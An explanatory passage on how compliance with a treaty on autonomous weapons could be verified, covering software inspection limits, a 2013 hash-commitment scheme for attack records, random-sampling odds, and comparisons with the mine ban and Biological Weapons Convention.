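Inspectors can count missiles or measure a stockpile of nerve gas. They would find it much harder to check whether a drone is autonomous, because a software update may allow a machine that once needed an operator's approval to search for its own targets. If the weapon is a changing network of sensors and launchers, there may be no single object to inspect.

Inspecting the software would help only partly. An inspector who found "person" among a recogniser's classes could not tell whether the drone attacks people or holds fire when it sees them. The inspector would have to examine what the program does with the label, and the army could replace the program after the visit. States may also refuse such access. Turkey stated that nothing in the September report requires anyone to share source code or training data.

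Checking attacks afterwards looks more promising. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a scheme in 2013 that works roughly as follows:

1. For each attack, the army records the sensor images, the operator's commands and the moment of target selection.
2. It computes a hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the record.
3. It sends the hash to an international body and keeps the file secret.
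4. If someone disputes the attack, the army hands over the file, and inspectors check that it still matches the hash.

The army has to submit the hash before it knows which attacks anyone will question, so it cannot rewrite a record after a scandal. It could still forge a record before submitting its hash, or leave an attack out. It also may not have a full record of an attack by a drone operating without a communications link.

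Random checks could add some deterrence. If ten of 1,000 recorded attacks broke the rules, inspectors who examined 50 at random would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one. They would need to examine about 260 for a 95% chance. This assumes that the records are honest and that an inspector can recognise a violation.

Treaties do not always require strict verification. The mine ban relies mainly on states' own annual reports, backed by monitoring from campaigners, and its members have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme in breach of it. Breaches of a treaty on autonomous weapons would be easier to hide than breaches of either of these, since a state could store the forbidden software and install it only when a war began.
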